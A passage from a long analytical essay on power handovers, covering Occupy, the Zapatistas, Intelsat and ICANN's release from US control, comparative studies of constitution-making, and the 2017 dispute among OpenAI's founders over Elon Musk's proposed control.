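In late October the assembly agreed to set up a spokes council for money and logistics, but kept control of political statements. Each working group sat together and chose one member, its "spoke", to speak for it after consulting the others. The spoke changed at every meeting so nobody became a permanent representative. Some occupiers feared the council would create a hierarchy, but it at least tied the right to decide to doing some of the work.

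The council had barely begun when police cleared the park on 15 November. Meetings continued indoors and elsewhere in the city, but participants argued about which groups belonged in the council, and a few people disrupted it repeatedly. Neither body had an accepted way to exclude them. By the spring of 2012 both had stopped functioning.

Freeman's prediction held up well at Occupy. Jonathan Smucker, an Occupy organiser, wrote in 2014 that the assembly was so cumbersome and easy to derail that many of the most active organisers, himself included, stopped going. Informal circles that nobody had chosen came to make many of the real decisions. Freeman had also warned about members who controlled something the group needed, such as a printing press. In 2014 several activists sued a former colleague whom they accused of locking them out of one of the movement's main Twitter accounts.

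The police eviction probably explains much of the speed of Occupy's collapse, because the camp had given people a shared home and a daily reason to reach agreement. Two months is also a short trial for any institution. But the organisers had proposed the spokes council while the camp was still standing, so they already thought the assembly was not coping.

### Necessary, sufficient or just useful?

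The Zapatistas contradict the strong claim that a hierarchical organisation can produce only more hierarchy, but they do not show that people can do without earlier practice. The villages had their own traditions of self-government, and in the 1970s and 1980s villagers had also worked on basic needs with the Catholic Church and left-wing movements, as Harvey points out. The army therefore did not have to teach them how to hold an assembly. This suggests that a holder may not need to be participatory from the start, as long as the people it controls can practise somewhere else.

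Occupy shows that a participatory beginning is not enough. It had open meetings from the first day, but no agreed membership, no way to enforce its decisions and no meeting place that the police could not clear. The Zapatistas had land, neighbours who had known each other all their lives and an armed force that made them dangerous to attack. The armed force, the least democratic part of the movement, gave them the protection that Boggs's councils lacked.

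When Hurricane Sandy hit New York in October 2012, Occupy veterans quickly organised a relief effort that drew tens of thousands of volunteers, and a study for the Department of Homeland Security praised it. From their time in Occupy, the veterans already knew each other and how to divide up work. The task was also narrow and urgent, the kind Freeman expected informal groups to handle well.

Expectations may matter as much as skills. The Zapatistas taught that those who govern must "command by obeying", which gave villagers a standard to hold their own officials to. In notebooks the movement produced for visitors in 2013, people who had served in the autonomous governments described many of the mistakes that Moisés would list ten years later. They noticed the gap between authorities and villages because they had learned to expect something better. But a remedy took another ten years, and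 it is hard to know whether the villages could have forced one without the army's support.

Neither case provides much evidence about governing millions of people. Occupy struggled to govern one park, and a Zapatista assembly consists of neighbours. The Zapatistas' 2023 reorganisation also weakened the higher levels, which a large society would need most.

The evidence also comes mostly from participants and their friends. Occupy's participants quarrelled in public, so a reader can compare their versions. The Zapatistas' explanation of why their councils ended comes mainly from two subcomandantes. The movement's self-criticism is more credible than its self-praise, but its leaders chose what to publish, and Baschet was still hoping for a fuller account from people who had served on the abolished councils.

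## Intelsat and ICANN: two global systems begun under United States control

Intelsat ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites, and ICANN coordinates the names and addresses that let computers find one another on the internet. Both have served people in almost every country, working on a far larger scale than the Zapatistas or Occupy. The United States government was behind both, and at first had far more control over them than anyone else. It gave up its dominant position in Intelsat in 1973, under a treaty that had obliged it to negotiate, and its formal role in ICANN's work in 2016, sixteen years after its own target date.

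### Why the United States wanted partners

The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first person in 1961, but the United States led in communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the United States did not use that lead to build a system of its own. President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race, and a system shared with other countries would be better propaganda than a purely American one. His government also hoped to win influence in developing countries, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving only rich countries.

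In 1962 Congress provided for the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company that was to set up a global system with other nations. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before it had an agreement with any foreign government.

Forethought concludes that foreign partners put no substantial pressure on the United States to share. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. The United States could have launched a global system alone, but it needed other countries' cooperation to operate one. A satellite could not carry calls to France unless France allowed a ground station, and an international body allocated the radio frequencies, with one vote per country.

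COMSAT hoped to negotiate with these countries one at a time, but the Europeans insisted on negotiating together, as the State Department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, reported in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* in March 1964. He thought COMSAT might be starting to realise that separate talks were "simply not possible". The European governments were harder to cheat when they negotiated as a group, like the captains who meet at a court in Myerson's model. Forethought regards the American promise to renegotiate later as largely a concession to them.

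The Soviet Union was harder to satisfy. In June 1964 talks described in Tubby's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*, Soviet officials complained that the plan based American control on telephone traffic and took little account of television. They also feared that the founders would impose harsh terms on poorer countries that joined later. The Americans replied that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years. The Soviet Union stayed out and in 1971 launched a rival system, Intersputnik, which remained small.

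### The arithmetic of the 1964 agreement

Intelsat began under an interim agreement that bound its members to negotiate permanent rules by a fixed date. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) gave each member as many votes as its percentage of the investment. The negotiators had based these percentages on estimates of how much each country would use the system. They counted long-distance domestic calls as well as international ones, which raised the American figure because it included calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

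The United States started with 61 of the 100 votes. Britain had 8.4, and France and West Germany had 6.1 each. When new members joined, all the founders' shares shrank in proportion, but the newcomers together could never hold more than 17 percent. If they held all 17 percent, each founder would keep 83 percent of its original share, which would leave the United States with 50.6 percent of the votes (61 × 0.83).

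| | Votes at the start | Votes if newcomers took the full 17 percent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| New members | 0 | 17.0 |

Forethought's report gives the original American share as 60.1 percent. This must be an error, because the founders' shares in the treaty add up to 100 percent only if the American share is 61. The difference matters because 83 percent of 60.1 is 49.9, so the United States would have risked losing its majority with the smaller share.

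Ordinary questions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could win alone as long as members with another 8.5 votes attended. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellites, the budget and the charges for using the system, needed 12.5 votes beyond the American ones. The Europeans could block these decisions if they all refused, because Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 votes between them. Britain, France and West Germany could not block them by themselves, because the other members besides the United States had 18.4 votes.

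But the Europeans could not delay the first satellites indefinitely. If the committee had not agreed after sixty days, the United States needed only 8.5 votes beyond its own for the main decisions required to start the system. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, and the United States had insisted on bringing them into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. Their votes would have stopped being enough as the membership grew and their combined share fell towards 7.1.

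The other members could never outvote the United States, so it could veto any decision. But it needed at least one ally to pass the most important ones, so it did not have full control. In practice, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

COMSAT cast the American votes, but it had more power than those votes gave it because it also managed the system on the committee's behalf. It prepared the budgets, recommended which satellites to build and chose the contractors, though the committee had to approve any contract above $500,000. The committee therefore depended on the company it was supposed to supervise for much of its information, which is consistent with Michels's argument.

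### Twenty-seven months of talks

American officials knew that their advantage might not last. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* said that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the system's early years, while the country had a monopoly on launch rockets and the technology. According to Forethought, the Americans wanted control over the first big decisions, above all the type of satellite, and were willing to accept less influence later in exchange.

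The treaty required the committee to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, in a report that represented all shades of opinion. The United States then had three months to call a conference, and the members were to aim for new rules by January 1970. Whatever form the rules took, membership had to be open to any country in the International Telecommunication Union, the body that coordinates telecommunications between states, and every party had to have a chance to help determine general policy.

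The duty had a weakness because the interim agreement would stay in force until a replacement took effect, so the United States would keep its majority if the talks failed. The replacement also could not take effect without members holding two thirds of the investment, a share the other members could not reach without the United States. Iraq's interim law, by contrast, set a penalty for missing its deadline.

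The Americans offered little at first. *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a briefing paper, summarises their proposals of October 1967, which would have kept COMSAT as manager "at least for the present" and added an annual assembly of "generally low key" importance. The conference opened in February 1969. In COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), Washburn, who later led the American delegation and chaired the conference, says the delegation's first head had expected to finish in a single meeting. The talks took 27 months, during which membership rose from 69 countries to 79.

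The arguments were mostly about COMSAT's role and whether members could build satellites for their own regions. The United States wanted a single system. France was the most vocal critic of the American position, and Australia and Japan produced the compromise that broke the deadlock in 1970. Countries could set up regional systems if they first consulted Intelsat, but its findings would not bind them. COMSAT fought hard for its own interests, and its chairman, James McCormick, seemed to Washburn to take the outcome almost as a personal defeat. In May 1971, 73 member countries voted for the new agreement, none against, and four abstained, according to the American Presidency Project. The agreement took effect in February 1973, three years late.

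Washburn thought COMSAT gave way because its managers saw that a growing organisation would have to become more international, and that other countries' traffic would grow faster than America's. He was proud of the agreement and may have made the company sound wiser than it was. The old rules did not force COMSAT to concede, since they would have preserved an American majority even if the American share of traffic had fallen to a third.

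But a majority would have been worth much less if other members were leaving. Any member could withdraw on three months' notice, and Europe wanted its own satellites. The United States had also achieved most of what it wanted by then. Intelsat had reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and it used the type of satellite that the American government preferred to AT&T's. This fits the pressure version of the claim reasonably well, because the United States gave up control to partners who could withhold their cooperation. It also shows that a founder can give up control of a system after making the choices it cares about most.

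### A veto the United States could no longer use alone

The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) contains the permanent terms. Voting power on a new Board of Governors was based on each member's actual use of the system, but no governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes. Any excess was divided equally among the other governors. A group of five or more small investors from the same region could also claim a seat, however little they had invested, but the board could have no more than five such seats.

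A decision could pass with the support of at least four governors holding two thirds of the votes. With 40 percent, the United States could still block it, because everyone else together had only 60 percent. So the treaty also let a decision pass if all but three governors agreed, regardless of how much each had invested. On a board of 25, for example, 22 governors could overrule the United States and two allies.

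Every member government had one vote in an Assembly of Parties, and every investor had one in an annual Meeting of Signatories. The assembly could amend the treaty and had to confirm the chief executive, but on general policy it was mostly limited to making recommendations. This was largely the low-key assembly the Americans had asked for. Day-to-day control passed to the board, where the countries that used the system most still had the most votes.

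COMSAT gave up management of Intelsat gradually. The treaty gave it a management contract for six more years, and COMSAT News' *COMSAT receives INTELSAT Management Services contract* (1974) gives the last day as 11 February 1979. At first, Intelsat's own staff could watch COMSAT negotiate major contracts but could not take part. A director general, answerable to the board, had to take charge of all management by the end of 1976 and supervise COMSAT for the rest of its contract. The gradual handover gave Intelsat time to hire people who understood the work, and the fixed end date kept the transition from becoming permanent.

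Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001. Fibre-optic cables and rival satellites had forced it to lower its prices, and its rule against price discrimination extended the cuts to developing countries, where it could otherwise have charged far more. With the Cold War over, the United States also had less reason to court those countries. Control by member states had lasted 28 years, and it ended because the richer members no longer thought it was worth keeping.

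### A date without a duty

The United States made no binding promise about the internet. The internet's domain name system translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root, at the top of this system, is a master list of endings such as .com and .fr. Computers worldwide rely on this list, so whoever controls it can decide which endings work.

Until 1998 much of this depended on a few contracts. Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California, had kept the lists of addresses since graduate school under contracts with the Defense Department's research agency. The company Network Solutions registered .com names and maintained the root under an agreement with the National Science Foundation. By 1998 many users lived outside the United States and wanted a say, and names had become valuable enough for businesses to fight over.

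The National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), published in June of that year, set out the Commerce Department's plan to withdraw and have a private non-profit corporation take over. Harvard University's *The Principles of the White Paper* reproduces the requirement that the corporation's structures reflect the "functional and geographic diversity of the Internet and its users". The government hoped to leave before 2000 and gave 30 September 2000 as an "outside" date. But by its own terms the plan did not have the force of law, and the date applied only if the new corporation was established and stable. The United States would judge whether it was, just as the KMT had judged when the Chinese people were ready.

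The paper also ruled out management by national governments or by bodies such as the United Nations, and most commenters on an earlier draft agreed. But this meant the government holding control had decided that no other government should inherit it.

Organisers set up ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, in California that autumn. In July 1999 the US Department of Commerce (1999) assured a congressional committee that it still meant to hand over control to a body protected "against capture by a self-interested faction". The deadline for the handover then passed, and the department kept renewing its agreements with ICANN. Under a separate contract of February 2000, ICANN did the technical work of maintaining the lists, but every change to the root needed the department's approval. In June 2005 the department announced that it would keep this power and gave no end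 date. The European Union and several other governments objected at a United Nations summit in Tunis that November, but obtained only a new forum for discussion.

### The directors whom internet users elected

Under ICANN's original plan, individual internet users would choose nine of its nineteen directors. In October 2000 ICANN held an online election for five of these seats, one for each region of the world. About 76,000 people had activated their membership and some 34,000 voted. They chose several outsiders, including Karl Auerbach, an American engineer who had criticised ICANN, and Andy Müller-Maguhn, a spokesman for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association.

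These were the only directors ICANN's users ever elected in this way. Stuart Lynn, ICANN's president, argued in 2002 that a self-selected electorate of unknown people was a fatal flaw. His objection had some merit, because the voters were a tiny fraction of the world's internet users, and campaigns in a few countries had greatly influenced who registered. Like Occupy's general assembly, the election had no settled membership. ICANN could have tried to build a better electorate, but a reform at the end of 2002 abolished the elected seats instead. A nominating committee chosen mostly by organised groups gained the right to fill eight of the fifteen voting seats on a smaller board.

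Auerbach, an elected director, had meanwhile sued to inspect ICANN's records without the restrictions its management had imposed, and won. The Commerce Department could have made its support for ICANN conditional on keeping the elections, but it renewed its agreement in September 2002, while the reform was under way, and the public lost influence it had gained during the transition to private control.

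### Surveillance and the end of the contract

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, began disclosing the scale of American surveillance. His disclosures made it much harder to defend the United States as a neutral guardian of the internet, even though the government's role in the root had not given it a way to read anyone's messages. In October the heads of ICANN and the main technical organisations jointly called for a faster move to global control. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, whose own communications had been a target, hosted an international meeting on internet governance in April 2014.

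The Commerce Department announced in March 2014 that it was ready to give up its contract with ICANN. It asked ICANN to bring together companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments to write a plan. The plan had to have broad support and preserve governance by this mix of groups. It also had to keep the system secure and stable, meet the needs of those who relied on ICANN's services and keep the internet open. The department would reject any plan that gave its role to a government or an intergovernmental organisation.

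Many participants saw that the handover could make ICANN less accountable. While the contract lasted, the department could threaten to give the work to someone else, and in 2012 it had rejected ICANN's first renewal bid for not meeting its requirements. Once the contract ended, nobody outside could discipline the board. The participants therefore insisted on new powers before the United States left, and they had leverage because the board needed their agreement to send a plan to Washington. The board resisted a proposal to make the community the corporation's sole legal member, and the two sides settled on a weaker version that still included the right to remove directors.

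Five groups now exercise these powers together. They represent the regional address registries, the operators of country endings such as .fr, the businesses and non-commercial organisations concerned with general endings such as .com, governments, and individual users. They can reject ICANN's budget, block changes to its bylaws and remove some or all of its directors. To dismiss the whole board, four groups must agree and no more than one may object, so any two groups can block the dismissal by objecting. Governments cannot take part when the dispute is about the board's decision to follow their advice.

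Some American politicians opposed the change to the end. Senator Ted Cruz argued that it would help authoritarian governments censor the internet, and Congress barred the department from spending money on the handover until the end of September 2016. Four states then asked a federal court in Texas to stop the handover. The judge refused on 30 September, and the contract expired at midnight.

The department could not take its role back under the old contract, but ICANN is still a California corporation subject to American law. In 2020 the state's attorney general urged ICANN to block the sale of the company that runs .org to private investors, and its board did so two weeks later. Many internet users welcomed the outcome, though most had no part in electing the attorney general. The case shows that American authorities kept some influence that other governments lacked.

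### What the treaty added

Intelsat's new rules came three years late, and the American contract with ICANN ended sixteen years after its target date. The Intelsat treaty had no penalty for delay, but it required the United States to call a conference and gave the other members the right to attend. Once 69 governments had met with a mandate to replace the existing rules, keeping them unchanged would have been a public failure. With ICANN, the United States decided whether to hold talks at all, and it broke no agreement when it announced in 2005 that it would keep its role.

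The legal form probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Intelsat's members were governments that controlled ground stations and telephone networks, and Europe negotiated as a bloc. Internet users were scattered and had no comparable way to refuse cooperation. Their governments could threaten to support a rival system of names, but this would have split the internet and hurt their own citizens. Until Snowden's disclosures, the United States lost little by keeping control. A treaty obligation might have brought an earlier conference on ICANN, but without stronger partners the conference might only have extended the existing arrangement again.

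The two handovers also benefited different people. Intelsat's members were states, and the telephone authorities or companies they chose to represent them. Kenyans with telephones gained a vote in the assembly through their government, though Kenya's vote on the board depended on its small share of the traffic. ICANN gave companies, engineers and campaigners powers that Intelsat had never offered them, if they had the time and money to take part in years of meetings. A committee represents individual users among the five groups, and since 2010 their organisations have chosen one of ICANN's directors, but the users themselves have not voted for a director since 2000.

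## What the historical cases share, and what studies of many countries add

Side by side, the ten historical cases answer the six test questions as follows.

| Case | Holder | Promise and date | Who could refuse or punish | What passed, and to whom | Could the holder take it back? | Did the excluded accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Bolsheviks | Elected assembly, on an inherited date | Nobody near Petrograd | Nothing; the assembly sat once | Did so at once | No |
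| Portugal | Armed Forces Movement | Elected assembly within 12 months | Rival officers, parties | All power, to elected civilians by 1982 | Not lawfully | Yes |
| Taiwan | KMT | Democracy after tutelage; no date it kept | Voters, trade partners, Washington | Parliament (1992) and presidency (1996), to voters | Not lawfully | Yes |
| Japan | United States | Withdrawal once Japan met conditions | Nobody, but Washington wanted an ally | Government, to the Diet in 1952 | Not lawfully | Mostly; conservatives dispute the origin |
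| West Germany | Three Western Allies | Review of their powers within 18 months | Nobody, but the Allies wanted German soldiers | Most powers, to elected Germans by 1955 | Until 1955 | Yes |
| Iraq | United States, then Shia and Kurdish leaders | Constitution by August 2005, amendments later | Sistani's followers; the Sunni veto fell short | Government, to the parties that won in 2005 | Not formally, but troops stayed | Most Sunni Arabs did not |
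| Zapatistas | EZLN | Civilian self-government; no date | Villagers, who could leave | Civil matters, to councils, then villages | Probably | Unclear |
| Occupy | None | Open meetings from the start | Just over a tenth of any meeting | Nothing to pass | Does not apply | Many organisers stopped attending |
| Intelsat | United States | Conference in 1969, new rules by 1970 | Partners, who could leave | Its majority, to other members in 1973 | Not alone | Mostly; the Soviet Union stayed out |
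| ICANN | United States | Withdrawal by September 2000, not binding | Few before 2013 | Oversight of the root, to ICANN and its community in 2016 | Not under the old contract | Partly; users lost their elected seats |

Holders of power who gave it up usually faced people who could harm their interests if they kept it, or wanted something they could get only with other people's goodwill. The Bolsheviks faced no such people and did not give up any power.

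Japan and West Germany are partial exceptions. Neither could have forced the Allies out, but the Cold War made the Allies want both as willing partners. ICANN is harder to explain by pressure. Even after Snowden's disclosures, nobody could have forced the United States to give up its formal role, though by then the role was of little value to it.

Most of the holders that yielded also had something to fall back on, such as a government of their own at home, good prospects in elections (Slater and Wong's explanation for the KMT) or a guaranteed role. The Bolsheviks had no such fallback. It is difficult to say how much the pressure achieved, because many of the holders under pressure also had little to fear from giving way.

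The new arrangements mostly served the people who had been able to press for them, as Myerson's model would lead us to expect. Among those with less leverage, Sunni Arabs in Iraq got only a promise of amendments, and ordinary internet users lost their elected directors. The cases give less support to the idea that late handovers transfer less power than early ones. The KMT waited four decades in Taiwan and then gave up more power than the occupiers of Iraq did after fourteen months.

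Ten cases chosen for their interest cannot show how common such handovers are. Famous handovers get more attention from historians than generals who promised elections and never held them. Treisman's much larger collection cannot show it either, because it leaves out rulers who kept their power. Several political scientists have therefore compared many countries at once, including ones where things went badly.

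### The trouble with comparing countries

Countries where power is already spread among parties, unions, churches and regions are more likely to start new institutions inclusively and more likely to stay democratic. An inclusive beginning may therefore predict democracy without causing it.

Imagine 200 countries that adopt new constitutions. In 100 of them power is already spread, and in the other 100 one group dominates. Twenty years later, 70 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second will be democracies, whether or not they begin inclusively. Suppose that 80 countries in the first group begin inclusively, but only 20 in the second. Of the 100 countries that begin inclusively, 60 will become democracies (56 from the first group and 4 from the second). Of the 100 that don't, only 30 will (14 and 16). An inclusive beginning seems to double the chance of democracy, even though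 it has no effect in this example.

The illusion disappears if we compare only countries in which power was spread to the same degree. Researchers attempt this by *matching* each country with others that resemble it in income, earlier democracy and so on. But nobody has a good measure of how power was spread in a hundred countries, so they have to use these traits as substitutes and hope they are close enough.

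Another method, *difference-in-differences*, compares how much countries changed instead of where they ended up. This removes the influence of anything permanent about a country, such as a long habit of debate. It doesn't help if the balance of power shifted just before the new constitution, and people tend to write constitutions after such shifts. A third method uses an *instrument*, something that affects how a country begins but has no other effect on how it turns out. Good instruments are rare in politics because things that affect how a country begins usually affect how it turns out in other ways too.

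### Peaceful campaigns and violent revolutions

Bayer, Bethke and Lambach (2016), in *The democratic dividend of nonviolent resistance*, studied whether democracies last longer when nonviolent campaigns of strikes, marches and boycotts helped bring them about. Their sample was 112 democracies that replaced autocracies between 1955 and 2006, according to Peace Science Digest's *Nonviolent Resistance Creates Strong Democracies*. They used survival analysis to estimate the risk that a surviving democracy would break down, and checked the result by matching. A nonviolent campaign cut that risk by more than half. The median democracy lasted 47 years after a nonviolent campaign and five years after a violent one.

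The second result suggests a much larger effect than the first, since halving a constant risk would only double the time a democracy lasts. This is probably because the medians compare peaceful campaigns with violent ones, while the halved risk compares peaceful campaigns with every other transition, including many with no campaign at all. Only democracies founded by about 1960 could have been observed for 47 years, so the 47-year figure must depend on very few democracies or on extrapolation. The risk estimate is therefore safer to use.

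Bayer and his colleagues think that the organisational culture of a nonviolent campaign carries over into the new democracy. Defenders of prefigurative politics believe something similar, and this study is their best statistical support. But a nonviolent campaign can succeed only where large numbers of people can organise and withhold their cooperation. Those people are still there after the dictator has gone, and they may protect the new democracy whatever their habits are. The study's weakest point is that matching on income or past democracy cannot separate these explanations.

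A later study, Bethke and Pinckney (2019), partly does so by combining matching with difference-in-differences, so that a country's lasting attitudes to democracy could not produce the result by themselves. It still found that nonviolent transitions led to better democracies, mostly because of freer expression and association. People need those freedoms to organise against a government, so the finding fits an explanation based on habits about as well as one based on power.

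Military involvement seems to reduce the democratic benefit of nonviolent revolts. *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* compares 36 successful revolts since 1945 and reports that democracy was less likely to follow when the armed forces had played a larger and more open part. Its measures are crude, as its authors admit. Portugal, where soldiers began the revolution, did much better than this pattern suggests.

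Violent social revolutions like Russia's are at the other extreme. Levitsky and Way (2022), in *Revolution and Dictatorship*, compared about twenty dictatorships founded by such revolutions since 1900, mainly by tracing the history of each. These regimes lasted nearly three times as long on average as other dictatorships, according to Democracy Paradox's *Why Social Revolutions Produce Durable Authoritarianism* (2022). Levitsky and Way attribute this to the wars that followed. A radical attempt to remake society provokes a violent reaction at home or abroad, which nearly destroys the new regime. If the regime survives, it has a united leadership and a strong, loyal army, and its rivals are dead, in exile or in prison.

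Unlike Goldman's, this explanation works even if the Bolsheviks' aims never changed, because after the war nobody was left who could have made them share power.

They measured how long dictatorships last, not whether power then passed to many people. This is the main limitation for this question, because a dictatorship that falls after ten years has often given way to another one. With so few regimes, it is also hard to separate the effect of revolution from that of communism, since many of the longest-lived were communist.

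### Democracy brought in from outside

Japan and West Germany are the usual evidence that an outside power can found a democracy. *Forced to Be Free* (Downes and Monten, 2013) examined 70 twentieth-century cases in which one state removed another's leader by force or threat, and matched them with similar countries that had no leader removed this way. Downes and Monten report in *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* that, on average, the countries with imposed leaders gained little democracy by comparison. Whether the intervening state was a democracy made no difference on average.

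Results were better where the intervening state built new institutions, for example by sponsoring elections, but only if the country was already fairly rich, with few ethnic divisions and some experience of representative government. Japan and West Germany had most of these advantages, while Iraq was deeply divided. Downes and Monten also point out that weak and poor states are the easiest to overthrow and the least likely to become democracies afterwards.

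*Article Review 26* (Peceny, 2014) examines this study's statistics, which show how much a fair comparison can matter. When Downes and Monten compared countries where the invader had promoted democratic institutions with the rest of their data, 6,618 observations in all, they found a strong positive effect. When they matched those countries with similar ones, the effect reached only the 10 percent level of significance, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten. Part of the apparent success probably came from which countries the invaders chose. But matching discards most of the data, which can make a real effect harder to detect.

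Peceny mainly objected to the choice of cases. Downes and Monten counted only interventions that removed a leader. This leaves out the Dayton agreement, which ended the war in Bosnia; several United Nations missions after which countries became stable democracies; and El Salvador in the 1980s, where the United States pushed an ally to liberalise without deposing him. Adding these would probably make intervention look better, but one would also have to add failures, such as American support for the losing side in Angola. Peceny suspected that the additions would cancel out but could not be sure. Nomikos, in *Replication data for*, a published reply to the article, reclassified some of the same cases as imposed democratisation and analysed them again, so the cases in the sample are also open to dispute.

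The later evidence is mostly discouraging. *Alexander B. Downes's Catastrophic Success* (2022) uses data from 1816 to 2008 and reports that foreign-imposed regime change more than doubles the risk of civil war over the next ten years. The risk rises most when the outsiders only install a new leader. In contrast, Economist Writing Every Day's *Liberal Democratic Institutions Generally Improve After US Military Intervention (Post-Cold War)* finds that liberal democracy scores generally rose after seven American interventions since 1990. But comparing scores before and after cannot show what would have happened without an invasion, and some of these countries started so low that their scores had little room to fall.

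### Who writes the constitution

*When Talk Trumps Text* (Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi, 2015) tests the origin question most directly. It covers 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011, and divides the making of each into drafting, debate and ratification. It rates each stage by whether leaders decreed the outcome, the public had a real part in it, or the process was mixed. Together, the ratings give each constitution a score from 0 to 6. The paper then uses regression to relate this score to the country's later level of democracy, controlling for income, foreign aid, region, ethnic diversity and earlier level of democracy.

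Each additional point went with a rise of about 1.2 in the first three years on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 for the most autocratic countries to +10 for the most democratic. The estimates for later years were somewhat higher. When Eisenstadt and his colleagues separated the stages, drafting mattered most. Public drafting added 2.24 points in the first three years, and they concluded that a referendum at the end could not make up for the "original sin" of leaving citizens out at the beginning. They describe 2.24 as the whole difference between decreed and public drafting, but their scoring implies that it is the effect of moving halfway from one to the other.

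The statistical evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the article suggests, although Iraq's experience seems to fit it. Only 17 constitutions in the dataset had public drafting, and missing data left 63 to 78 constitutions in the main regressions. The estimated effect of public debate was about half that of drafting, but so imprecise that the true effects could easily be equal. Ratification also had a significant effect on the article's other democracy index eight to ten years later. It is reasonable to conclude that participation is associated with later democracy, but much less certain that the first stage is the one that matters.

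Eisenstadt and his colleagues considered whether countries with public processes were already democratic. Most were not, since only 40 percent had a positive Polity score beforehand, compared with 80 percent afterwards. But a low score describes the old regime's rules, and power may already have shifted before those rules changed. For example, they count Benin's 1990 national conference as public drafting. Benin was then a dictatorship, but the state was bankrupt, unpaid civil servants were on strike, and the president called the conference because he was running out of alternatives.

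Their instrument, the number of general strikes in the three years before a new constitution, has the same difficulty. They assumed that strikes affect later democracy only by opening up the way the constitution is made. That is hard to believe, because workers who can stop a country's economy can also punish a president who cancels the next election. The apparent effect of participation in drafting could be an effect of strong unions.

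Two of the three, Eisenstadt and Maboudi, later changed their emphasis. Their *Being There Is Half the Battle* (2019) used 195 constitutions from about 40 years to separate how many citizens took part from how many of the country's main groups had a place in the process, which the earlier score had partly combined. When they considered both, it was the inclusion of groups that mattered. Colombia in 1991 and Tunisia in 2014 became more democratic with little mass participation. Iceland, Egypt and Chile had the most widespread public participation on record in the 2010s, but Iceland's parliament never adopted the citizens' draft, Egypt's army suspended the new constitution after about six months, and Chile's 2016 consultation did not lead to a new constitution.

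Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer (2021), in *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*, go further and reject the idea that democracy needs direct popular involvement in constitution-making. They argue that a new constitution is likely to strengthen liberal democracy when political elites with different bases of support have to agree on it. None of them can be sure of governing next, so they all want protection for the opposition. West Germany's Parliamentary Council is close to this ideal. Their difference-in-differences analysis of constitutions from 1900 to 2015 supports the argument.

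They expected the benefit to be larger in the short term, because whoever governs may go back on the bargain once the balance between the parties changes. In Tunisia, for example, President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021 and replaced the 2014 constitution in 2022.

The design accounts for permanent differences between countries, which most of this research cannot do. But elites usually have to bargain because an opposition has recently become too strong to ignore, and that opposition might have brought more democracy even under the old constitution.

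### Participation or a balance of power?

Origins predict outcomes, but not very well. Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi's main regressions explain between 30 and 42 percent of the variation in later democracy, even with income, region, earlier democracy and other factors included alongside the way each country made its constitution. Most of the variation therefore depended on something else. Anyone who knew only how the institutions of Portugal, Japan and Iraq began would probably have expected the best outcome in Iraq, since it had both an elected assembly and a referendum. The impossibility version of the claim requires a far stronger relationship between origins and outcomes.

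A balance of power probably matters more than early participation. When researchers measured the presence of organised groups separately from the number of citizens taking part, the groups mattered more. Levitsky and Way trace the longest dictatorships to the destruction of rivals. The strikes that were supposed to isolate the effect of participation are also a form of pressure. This evidence isn't conclusive, because no study has measured the balance of power directly and then tested what participation adds to it.

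The two also overlap more in practice than they do in a regression. A nonviolent campaign is both mass participation and a force that a government has to reckon with. Participation seems most useful when it strengthens an organisation that can still refuse something afterwards, as Portugal's election strengthened the Socialists. Iraq's questionnaires did not strengthen any such organisation.

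## OpenAI and Anthropic: what was promised about sharing control and what was done

OpenAI and Anthropic have warned for years that AGI could give a few people too much power. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 largely because they feared that Google would build AGI first. Some of its senior staff left in 2020 after disagreements about how to develop AI safely, and founded Anthropic. Both companies have since set up bodies meant to restrain them, and have asked members of the public how their systems should behave.

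These measures are easy to confuse. Lazar and Pascal pointed out that public input is not control. A company that binds itself to an outside body must obey that body on certain matters, but the people affected may have no say in choosing its members. Oversight by elected government gives voters some influence, but only over what the law covers and only in places that pass such laws.

### An offer to give up control later

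In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory that needed far more money, and its founders discussed creating a company. Elon Musk, then its main donor, wrote in an email that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to about twelve people, or perhaps sixteen if it ended up deciding the fate of the world.

Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, replied on 20 September for himself and Greg Brockman, another founder. He wrote that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want that, but the negotiations had convinced them that control mattered greatly to him. Sutskever argued that they had founded OpenAI to avoid an AGI dictatorship, so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. In the same message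 he told Altman that they did not understand why being chief executive mattered so much to Altman.

OpenAI's founders were arguing about the commitment problem. Musk offered no date for giving up control, and nobody could have made him do so once AGI existed. His colleagues could refuse him control in 2017 because he still needed them to build AGI. The talks failed, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

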